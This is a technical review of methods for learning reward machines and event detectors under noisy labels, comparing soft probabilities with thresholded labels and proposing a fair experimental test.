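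In a version of OfficeWorld where the agent had to collect coffee, then mail, then reach the office, a sensor that was always wrong did as well as one that was always right, with a median of 776,000 steps for both. The agent knew the error rates, so it could reverse every reading from the wrong sensor. In all these experiments, the simulated readings followed the error rates that the agent assumed, so they don't show how well the method works when the assumed rates are wrong. The search also became impractically slow for machines with more than seven states.

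The method requires a fixed layout. If someone moves the coffee machine, or a drawer opens and closes, the map has no single truth value to converge to. Verginis and colleagues leave such cases to future work. The method also never uses rewards to update the map, so a success cannot raise the estimated probability that a cell contains coffee, as it could with smoothing.

### Training the detector for a given machine

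Neural Reward Machines, a framework by Umili and colleagues, trains the detector from rewards, but the user has to supply the machine. For instance, the machine specifies that the agent must visit a pickaxe, a door and lava in any order, and the detector has to learn what each of them looks like.

The detector is a neural network that takes one observation and returns a probability for each of five symbols: pickaxe, lava, door, gem and empty cell. It treats exactly one symbol as true at each step, so recognising symbols becomes ordinary classification. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) makes the same simplification. The machine's fixed transition matrices turn the symbol probabilities into a belief over machine states and a predicted reward at every step. Gradient descent then adjusts the detector to reduce the cross-entropy between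 predicted and actual rewards.

This training alternates with learning to act. The detector starts with random weights and trains after every 120 episodes on everything the agent has recorded. The policy receives the observation and the current belief over machine states. Because the detector keeps changing, beliefs stored from earlier episodes go out of date. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco point out in their 2026 paper on DeepDFA that this complicates algorithms that learn from stored experience. The experiments therefore use A2C, which learns only from fresh experience.

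The detector learns little from a reward given only for success. In the task with three items, every unsuccessful episode receives zero, whichever items the agent visited. A success shows that the last observation was a pickaxe, a door or lava, but not which one, and does not identify the earlier observations. Umili and colleagues therefore use a reward that depends on the distance between the machine's state and the goal. This reward changes each time the agent reaches a required item for the first time, so it shows when an event occurred but not which event it was. It provides much more information than the outcome of an episode, but whoever supplies it must already be able to detect the agent's progress.

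Umili and colleagues tested two kinds of observation in the same grid world. The agent received its coordinates in the map environment and a 64-by-64-pixel picture in the image environment. They used eight tasks, four of which included items to avoid, with five runs per task. The agent earned rewards between those of a recurrent network without a machine and those of an agent given the true labels. Its rewards were close to those of the agent with true labels, especially in the map environment. The recurrent network often settled on a poor policy, most often in tasks with items to avoid.

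Outcomes alone can be enough to train a detector if the sequences are short and varied. For the 2026 DeepDFA paper, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco trained a detector on sequences of handwritten zeros and ones, labelling each sequence only with whether it satisfied a known rule. The training set contained every pattern of up to five symbols, whereas an agent that rarely succeeds has no such complete set to learn from. Across 20 rules, the trained system classified sequences of 10 and 15 images more accurately than recurrent networks and transformers did.

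A system can classify sequences correctly even when its detector identifies the wrong symbols. *Time to Reason* measures symbol accuracy directly, again with known rules. With two classes of image, all three methods that used the rules recognised the symbols almost perfectly. With eight classes, only the paper's own method stayed accurate as sequences grew longer. The accuracy of purely neural methods fell towards chance as the number of classes increased.

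### Learning both from raw observations

In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) remove the remaining assumption. They use the same model but initialize the detector and the transition and reward matrices randomly, then train all three together to predict the observed rewards. The user chooses only the number of symbols and the number of states. A softmax with a temperature of 0.5 sharpens both the transitions and the detector's output, which pushes the detector's output toward a single symbol per step.

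Dewidar and Umili repeated the map and image tasks of Neural Reward Machines. They gave the model the correct number of symbols, five, and either 5 or 30 states. Over five runs per task, the agent generally earned higher training rewards than one with a recurrent network. The difference was largest in tasks with items to avoid. Dewidar and Umili suggest that the immediate penalty for touching a forbidden item makes it easier to learn what that item looks like. Results were similar for coordinates and images.

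They report only rewards. They do not convert the learned matrices into a discrete automaton, compare them with the true machine, or check what each symbol responds to. Models with 5 and 30 states earned almost the same rewards, so the rewards are little evidence of the learned structure. The agent's policy also receives the observation, and it can learn useful behaviour from any belief vector that retains useful information about the past, even if the vector does not track the true state of the task.

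Dewidar and Umili acknowledge that assuming a known number of symbols is unrealistic in many settings. With too few symbols, the detector has to give the same symbol to events that have different effects in the task. With too many, it can split one event in two, for example by giving each of the two coffee machines its own symbol, and the automaton then needs duplicate transitions.

### Swapped and merged symbols

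A detector can assign the wrong symbols and still predict every reward, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. Because the action is the same, the car can learn a "red light" symbol that responds to either and still stop correctly every time. The mistake becomes dangerous when a new rule allows the car to proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians, because the car may have no working symbol for pedestrians.

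If a task requires coffee and mail in any order, swapping the two symbols in its reward machine doesn't change the rewards. If a task accepts either coffee or water, the two symbols can be merged. Verginis and colleagues note that a machine can still predict every reward when the agent's map labels a water cell as coffee. Other mistakes, such as a false obstacle in a corridor, can make it impossible for any machine to fit the rewards.

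Umili and colleagues count how many ways of reassigning the symbols leave the rewards unchanged. A reassignment maps each of the five symbols to one of the five, possibly sending several to the same one, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 in total. Their algorithm tests each one on short sequences, discards it as soon as it changes a reward, and lengthens the sequences only where they can still reveal something new. The counts below include the correct assignment, and the last column shows where they come from:

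| Task | Assignments that preserve every reward | Source of the freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b in any order | 54 | a and b can swap; the other three are interchangeable (2 × 3³) |
| Visit a, b and c in any order | 24 | a, b and c can trade places; the other two are interchangeable (3! × 2²) |
| Visit a, then b | 27 | the other three are interchangeable (3³) |
| Visit a and b in any order, avoid c | 8 | a and b can swap; the other two are interchangeable (2 × 2²) |
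| Visit a, then b, avoid c | 4 | the other two are interchangeable (2²) |
| Visit a, then b, avoid c and d | 4 | c and d are interchangeable (2²) |

The learned detector can confuse symbols that the machine treats alike. The Coffee task has the form "visit a, then b, avoid c", and its remaining two symbols are mail and empty cells. All four assignments get coffee, the office and decorations right, and differ only on mail and empty cells. An order requirement and a penalty thus provide much of the information needed to identify the events.

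These counts assume that the learner has seen every possible sequence. Real data cover fewer sequences, so more combinations of detector and machine fit them. If the agent has never entered the office without coffee and sees only final outcomes, a detector that reports coffee in every empty corridor is consistent with all of those outcomes. A reward for progress would expose this mistake, because the agent would receive it at the coffee machine and not in the corridor.

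When the learner also infers the machine, the symbols have no meaning in advance. If the detector uses symbol 3 for coffee and symbol 5 for the office, the machine requires 3 and then 5. Five symbols can be renamed in 5! = 120 ways without changing the rewards or the structure of the task. But a person who wants to read the machine must first find out what each symbol stands for. This weakens the claim by Dewidar and Umili that their automata are more explainable than a recurrent network.

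### What a few true labels add

High accuracy on rewards cannot reveal a shortcut, so Marconato and colleagues consider additional information, most directly examples labelled with the correct symbols. In the idealised count, one labelled image of coffee reduces the 54 assignments for "coffee and mail in any order" to 27, because it also determines which symbol means mail. One label for each of the other three symbols leaves only the correct assignment. In practice, a label determines the symbol only for images that the detector treats as similar, so a coffee machine seen from an unusual angle may need its own label.

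Training on outcomes strengthens whichever assignment of symbols the detector already favours. Suppose the agent visits a coffee machine and a mail room, the task requires both, and the episode succeeds. The detector gives each image the correct symbol with probability 0.7 and the other place's symbol with probability 0.3. Success is possible if both assignments are right (0.49) or both are wrong (0.09), so the revised probability that they are right is 0.49/0.58, or 0.84. If the detector had started at 0.3, the same success would have lowered that probability to 0.16 and pushed the detector towards swapping the symbols. At exactly 0.5, the outcome would have changed nothing. A few labels can therefore be enough for training on outcomes to favour the correct assignment, provided they move the detector above 0.5.

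A pretrained detector, such as a vision-language model, provides a similar start for every symbol. Where the machine treats two symbols alike, the outcome is equally likely with either, so q equals p and training on outcomes does not directly change the pretrained answer. The detector can still drift, because adjusting the network for one symbol can change its output for another. A detector with systematic errors may also initially favor the wrong symbol for some images, for example if it regularly mistakes a printer for a coffee machine.

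Training on several tasks is another remedy. Adding a task that requires coffee before mail rules out the swap that the unordered task allowed. Marconato and colleagues also suggest editing the rules and several changes to the training objective, but conclude that finding an effective remedy that doesn't require substantial labelling is still an open problem.

Learning correct symbols is useful when an agent has more than one task. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) explains that a labelling function over a set of propositions gives a meaning to every reward machine that uses them. An agent can therefore reuse a detector with correct symbols in new machines without further training, but a detector that learned a shortcut on the first task may fail on the second.

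### Inferring labels from an expert's behaviour

Labels can also be inferred by watching an expert agent. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* does this without being given rewards, labels or a detector. Its inputs are a model of how the environment responds to actions, an upper limit on the number of machine states, and the expert's policy, which is the probability of each action after each history of visited cells.

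The method relies on pairs of histories that end in the same cell but lead the expert to act differently. Since the cell is the same, the two histories must have brought the machine to different states. The method gives these pairs to a SAT solver, which searches for a labelling of the cells and a transition function under which the two histories in every pair lead to different states.

The paper proves that the learner needs histories of at most |S| × u² steps, where |S| is the number of cells and u is the limit on machine states. Any solution that satisfies all the constraints up to that length also satisfies those from longer histories. This is because there are at most |S| × u² combinations of a cell, a state of the true machine and a state of the inferred one, so a longer history must repeat a combination. Removing the steps between the repetitions leaves the final cell and both machines'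 final states unchanged, and the shortened history provides the same evidence. For a grid of 16 cells and a limit of four states, the bound is 256 steps.

In the experiments, histories of nine steps were enough to recover the machine and the labelling. In one task the expert carried items between two places in a 4 by 4 grid while avoiding a danger zone, and in another it patrolled four rooms in order. The solver returned 12 solutions for the first task and 36 for the second, all of which were the true machine and labelling under different names. This is direct evidence that a learner can recover both, which the rewards in the neural experiments do not provide.

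The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, and the patrol task produced about 414 million informative pairs at nine steps. An active version of the method queries the expert's behaviour only where the answer would eliminate many candidate machines. It searches for pairs of histories that lead to the same state in about half of the remaining machines and to different states in the other half. This version stored 292,000 pairs and took about half as long, even though it covered histories of up to 13 steps.

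The proof and experiments assume a small, discrete environment and exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities. A learner that estimates them from a limited number of demonstrations would sometimes find a difference where none exists, and so add a constraint that the true machine violates. The paper leaves robustness to such errors, and the extension to camera images, for later work.

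## Whether probabilities recover the machine better than thresholded labels

### What a cut-off discards

How much information thresholding loses depends on how many different probabilities the detector can produce. In Parac and colleagues' main experiments, the detectors are yes-or-no sensors with fixed error rates, so each proposition has only two possible probabilities. For a coffee detector with a confidence of 0.8, the probability is 0.8 when it detects coffee and about 0.0001 when it doesn't.

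When a sensor reports only two values, 0.8 and 0.0001, any cut-off between them turns 0.8 into a yes and 0.0001 into a no. A learner that knows the sensor's error rates can reverse this by replacing each yes with 0.8 and each no with 0.0001. This recovers the original probabilities, so every candidate machine receives the same score as before. A learner that treats each yes as certain does worse, but only because it ignores the error rates. The full belief update of Parac and Ardon already works from hard labels and error rates.

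In the main experiments with Prob-IRM, all detections by the same sensor are equally doubtful, so these experiments cannot show whether it helps to know that one coffee detection is more doubtful than another. The trained classifiers in a later experiment could in principle provide graded scores, but Parac and colleagues did not compare soft and thresholded labels there.

A cut-off loses information when confidence varies from one reading to the next. Suppose a calibrated coffee detector reports 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 equally often. Coffee is then present half the time, so there is one bit of uncertainty before each reading. The reported probability removes 0.28 bits of it on average. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probability of coffee is 0.75 after a yes and 0.25 after a no, so the label removes only 0.19 bits. With a cut-off of 0.7, the label removes 0.17 bits.

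That loss can decide which machine the learner chooses. Suppose the mail detector has the same four levels and the office detector is always right. One candidate machine requires coffee and then the office, and another requires mail and then the office. The learner has two episodes, both ending at the office:

| Outcome | Coffee | Mail | Coffee machine's probability | Mail machine's probability |
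|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unfinished | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The soft labels favour the coffee machine by 0.36 to 0.06, or 6 to 1. After thresholding at 0.5, both traces contain coffee, mail and the office, so the two machines tie, even if the learner knows that each positive label means a probability of 0.75. A threshold of 0.7 would separate the machines, but it would treat a probability of 0.6 the same as 0.1 and overstate the odds as about 16 to 1.

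### The test with cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.9

Parac and colleagues tested thresholding within Prob-IRM on the Coffee task. The coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy, with a confidence of 0.8. The agent performed well with a cut-off of 0.7 but failed to learn a machine with a cut-off of 0.9.

The two possible values explain both results. Every cut-off from just above 0.0001 to just below 0.8 produces the same labels, so the result for 0.7 applies to that whole range. A cut-off of 0.9 rejects every detection. All traces are then empty after compression, so no machine can distinguish those in which the agent delivered the coffee, broke a decoration or ran out of time.

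Parac and colleagues conclude that thresholding is brittle, because it requires knowing the detector's posterior or tuning the cut-off, while belief updating requires neither. They are right that belief updating is more convenient. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 would have worked here, but in the earlier example, where a detection meant a probability of 0.48, it would erase every office detection. With a yes-or-no sensor, though, the problem is easy to avoid, because the reports fall into two groups and any cut-off between them works.

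The test does not show that the probabilities beat a well-chosen cut-off. The result at 0.7 suggests that Prob-IRM can learn without them on this task. That learner treated every detection as certain, although one in five was false. It still learned a useful machine, presumably because it could leave contradictory traces unexplained for a finite penalty. But Coffee is the easiest of the six tasks, and the test measured the agent's return, not whether the machine was correct.

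### Why the comparison with ISA is confounded

ISA's poor results under noise could come from either of two differences between it and Prob-IRM:

| | Must fit every trace | May leave traces unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Takes labels as certain | ISA | Prob-IRM with a cut-off of 0.7 |
| Keeps the probabilities | not tested | Prob-IRM |

The requirement to fit every trace is enough to cause serious trouble. As calculated earlier, 100 steps of wandering have a 37 per cent chance of producing a false coffee detection, so ten such traces have a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one. ISA then has to build a machine that fits the error or find no machine.

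The untested combination would be hard to build by sampling. If a detector reports coffee with probability 0.4, only some samples from a successful episode will contain coffee. An exact learner would have to accept every sample, including those in which the agent went to the office without coffee.

ISA's agent also tracks a single machine state from the raw detections, so tracking errors can lower its return even when its machine is correct. The noisy-symbol experiment by Umili and Capobianco does not separate the two differences either, so it has the same limitation as the table.

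Comparing results within the right-hand column of the table is more informative, because only the use of probabilities changes there. Both versions of Prob-IRM did well on the Coffee task.

### Using confidence to weight examples

The closest experiments to a controlled test come from learning logical rules, not automata. Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), in *FFNSL*, used ILASP and a faster relative, FastLAS, to learn rules from images that a neural network had already classified. They keep only the network's most likely class for each image, so the symbols are hard. The confidence enters as the penalty for leaving an example unexplained:

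penalty = ⌊100 × lowest confidence in the example⌋ + 1

If the network recognises four playing cards with confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94, the example has a penalty of 81. Cunnington and colleagues also ran the same learner on the same hard symbols but gave every example the same penalty. Both versions could leave examples unexplained, so the comparison avoids the problem with ISA.

They also compared two kinds of network, an ordinary softmax classifier and EDL-GEN. EDL-GEN also trains on generated images unlike its normal training data, so that it learns to report low confidence when an image is unfamiliar. To produce errors, they replaced some images with ones the networks had not trained on, such as cards from a different deck.

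The ordinary classifier was overconfident on the new cards. On a Captain America deck, it classified only 7 per cent of the cards correctly, yet 96 per cent of its predictions had a confidence of at least 0.95. EDL-GEN was about as inaccurate, but only 10 per cent of its predictions reached that level.

Cunnington and colleagues tested the learned rules on the correct symbols, which separates errors in the rules from errors in the classifier. For the three tasks other than indoor scenes, they compared the penalties over 50 runs with at least 80 per cent of the data altered, because the rules were mostly accurate below that level:

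| Task | Ordinary classifier: effect of confidence weights | EDL-GEN: effect of confidence weights |
|---|---|---|
| Card game, two of the altered decks | Little or none | Little or none |
| Card game, hardest deck | None | More accurate rules |
| Sudoku validity, 4 × 4 and 9 × 9 | More accurate rules | More accurate rules |
| Crop yield | Not the main difference | Very little |

In the card game, the learner had 104 examples from which to discover that the highest card in the first player's suit wins. For the two decks where the weights made little difference, rules learned with EDL-GEN were better than those learned with the ordinary classifier, because EDL-GEN's predictions produced fewer wrong examples. On those decks, a more accurate detector therefore mattered more than better confidence estimates.

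The 4 × 4 Sudoku task gives the clearest evidence that confidence can help. EDL-GEN classified individual rotated digits more accurately than the ordinary classifier, but its errors produced more examples that contradicted the correct rules. The rules learned with EDL-GEN were therefore less accurate than those learned with the ordinary classifier under constant penalties, but more accurate with confidence weights. The ordinary classifier's confidence also varied enough to be useful in this task.

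To explain these differences, Cunnington and colleagues calculated the share of the total penalty that belonged to correct examples. With constant penalties, this share equals the fraction of examples that are correct. If 20 of 104 examples are correct, their share is 19 per cent. If the correct ones have an average penalty of 80 and the others 30, the share doubles to 39 per cent. In the card game, the overconfident classifier's penalties gave nearly the same share as constant penalties, while EDL-GEN's gave a higher one. A higher share did not always lead to better rules, since EDL-GEN also raised it on crop yield with almost no effect on accuracy.

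Useful weights can also make the search easier. In a task that grouped indoor scenes into categories such as "home" and "store", confidence weights helped FastLAS find better rules within a ten-minute limit. This was a single run, and some of the advantage might disappear with more time. In the card game, ILASP needed less time with EDL-GEN than with the ordinary classifier as more of the images changed.

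The penalties differed in size as well as in how they varied. In the card game, the constant penalty was 10, while a confident example had a penalty of about 100. Larger penalties encourage the learner to fit more examples. With the overconfident classifier, nearly all penalties were close to 100, yet the results matched those with a constant of 10. This rough comparison suggests that the size of the penalties probably mattered little in that task, but it does not show whether size mattered in Sudoku.

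These experiments test whether confidence helps a learner decide which thresholded examples to trust, but not whether it helps recover an event to which the detector assigned a low probability. If coffee has a probability of 0.4, this method records no coffee and gives the trace a lower weight, whereas Prob-IRM would include coffee in some of its samples.

Taking the lowest confidence also becomes misleading for long traces. If 16 independent digits each have a confidence of 0.95, the chance that all are right is 0.44. For 81 digits it is under 0.02. The method gives both examples the same penalty of 96. The discrepancy would be larger for an OfficeWorld episode, which has hundreds of steps and eight propositions.

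### How miscalibration changes the machine

A single confident error can make the likelihood decisively favor the wrong machine. Suppose the true task is to get coffee and then go to the office, and the learner has ten successful episodes. The office detector is always right. The coffee detector finds the coffee in nine episodes and misses it in one. A rival machine requires mail instead of coffee, and the mail detector reports 0.5 every time because its view is blocked.

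The table varies how confidently the coffee detector reports the same nine correct readings and one error. The last column shows how many correct readings the coffee machine needs to offset one missed coffee.

| Coffee report: found / missed | Likelihood ratio, coffee machine to mail machine | Expected number explained, coffee machine | Correct readings needed per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 4.1 to 1 | 5.8 | 2 |
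| 0.9 / 0.1 | 40 to 1 | 8.2 | 3 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 1.0 to 1 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 0.9999 / 0.0001 | 0.1 to 1 | 9.0 | 13 |

If 0.9 and 0.1 are the calibrated values, the evidence clearly favours the true machine. At 0.9999 and 0.0001, it favours the mail machine by 10 to 1. Greater confidence can raise the score of a correct reading only slightly, because no probability exceeds 1, but it can lower the score of an error without limit.

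The expected number of episodes explained, by contrast, always favors the true machine. The mail machine's expected number is 5 in every row, and extreme confidence only brings the true machine's closer to nine. Thresholding at 0.5 gives the true machine exactly nine episodes in every row and the mail machine none. The objective that makes best use of calibrated probabilities is therefore also the most harmed by overconfidence.

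An overconfident detector also removes most of the difference between Prob-IRM and thresholding. If the detector reports a probability of 0.9999 for an event, all ten samples from an episode contain the event except in about one episode in a thousand. Prob-IRM then learns from what are effectively ten copies of the thresholded trace. The ordinary classifier in the card game had a similar effect because its confidence weights were almost constant.

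Underconfident scores make rival machines harder to separate. When there are no errors, the learner needs six readings at 0.9 to favour the coffee machine by 20 to 1, but 17 readings at 0.6. A penalty on size can then lead the learner to choose a machine that is too simple. If the rival had the same likelihoods but one state fewer, a penalty of 2 per state would outweigh the evidence in the first row of the table but not in the second.

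Small probabilities need particular care because each episode contains many of them. If a detector reports 0.0001 at each of 100 steps where the event is absent, about 1 per cent of sampled traces contain a false event. If it reports 0.01, about 63 per cent do. The belief update gives traces with a false event the same total probability. Yet a reliability diagram with bins of width 0.1 puts both reports in the same bin, and the difference between them adds less than 0.01 to the expected calibration error.

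A common remedy for overconfidence is to keep every report between 0.01 and 0.99. In the ten successes, this would restore a ratio of about 9 to 1 in favour of the coffee machine, but it would add many false events in a long episode. It is better to set a minimum on the probability of each episode's whole outcome. A minimum of 0.01 gives a ratio of about 10 to 1 and leaves the reports at individual steps unchanged.

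Miscalibration also affects when Prob-IRM searches for a new machine. If the current machine gives a successful episode a probability of 0.0001, the cross-entropy error for that episode is 9.2, which is enough to keep the average above the threshold of 0.6 even if the next 14 episodes have no error. Underconfident detectors can trigger a search even when they make no mistakes. If they report 0.7 for both coffee and the office on each successful delivery, the true machine gives each success a probability of 0.49, and the resulting error of 0.71 is above the threshold.

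Thresholding avoids many of these problems because it uses only the order of the scores. If a distortion makes every score more or less extreme without changing their order, an adjusted cut-off selects the same detections. Both finding that cut-off and calibrating the probabilities require some evidence about which detections are right. A team with few labelled examples might do better with a cut-off, even if the original scores contain more information.

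### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would give the same learner three versions of the same traces, with finite penalties in each case:

| Input | Accounts for errors | Distinguishes doubtful readings from clear ones |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels at the best cut-off | no | no |
| The same labels with measured error rates | yes | no |
| Soft labels | yes | yes |

Comparing hard labels with and without error rates would show how much it helps to know how often the detector is wrong. Comparing hard labels with error rates to soft labels would show how much graded confidence adds. With yes-or-no sensors, the last two inputs should give the same result, which provides a check on the experiment.

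The traces should be fixed in advance. If each learner trained its own agent, finding a better machine early would lead to more successes and so better data, and the experiment would no longer compare only the labels. The total penalty should also be the same for each input, or the researchers should tune it separately for each with equal effort. Otherwise, changing the weights could also change how large a machine the learner tends to select.

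A simulator can vary calibration alone by drawing each score from a known distribution, calculating the exact posterior and dividing its logit by a constant T. A probability of 0.9 becomes 0.999 when T is one third and 0.675 when T is 3. The order of the scores stays the same, so the hard labels do not change if the cut-off is rescaled in the same way. Any change in the soft-label results is then due to calibration.

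Another set of traces should contain errors that repeat whenever the agent returns to the same place. Li and colleagues found that such errors can make independent belief updating fail even when the reward machine is known, so a test with only independent errors would favour soft labels.

The main measure should be whether the learned machine is equivalent to the true one. Researchers can check this by running both machines in parallel and searching for a pair of states in which they disagree about the outcome. A ten-state candidate and a four-state true machine form only 40 pairs, so with OfficeWorld's 256 labels the search examines at most 10,240 transitions. It also returns a shortest sequence on which the machines disagree, such as going to the office without coffee.

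Some disagreements involve sequences that the environment cannot produce, so a second check should include the agent's position. On a grid of 108 cells with four moves, this check requires at most 17,280 transitions. Parac and Ardon already use equivalence to assess machines that a language model writes from task descriptions. The machines matched the reference in 114 of 120 runs, and the other six runs produced malformed machines.

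When a learned machine is not equivalent to the true one, its accuracy on the true labels shows how close it came, but that accuracy needs a baseline for comparison. In Cunnington and colleagues' card game, always naming the first player as the winner would be right on 38.6 per cent of the test hands. In OfficeWorld, a machine that never accepts would be right about every unfinished episode, so researchers should average accuracy over the three outcomes. The number of states left after minimisation would show whether the learner had added states to fit detection errors.

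The test should also measure reward separately, using each learned machine to guide a newly trained agent once with the noisy labels and once with the true ones. A machine that earns high reward only with noisy labels may be compensating for a flaw in the belief update, as probably happened when Prob-IRM's learned machine outperformed the handwritten one.

The test also needs enough runs. If soft labels recovered the true machine 80 per cent of the time and hard labels 60 per cent, the standard error of the difference would be about 28 percentage points with five runs each and 9 with 50. Using the same traces for every input would reduce the standard error further, because an unusually difficult set of traces would affect all the learners.
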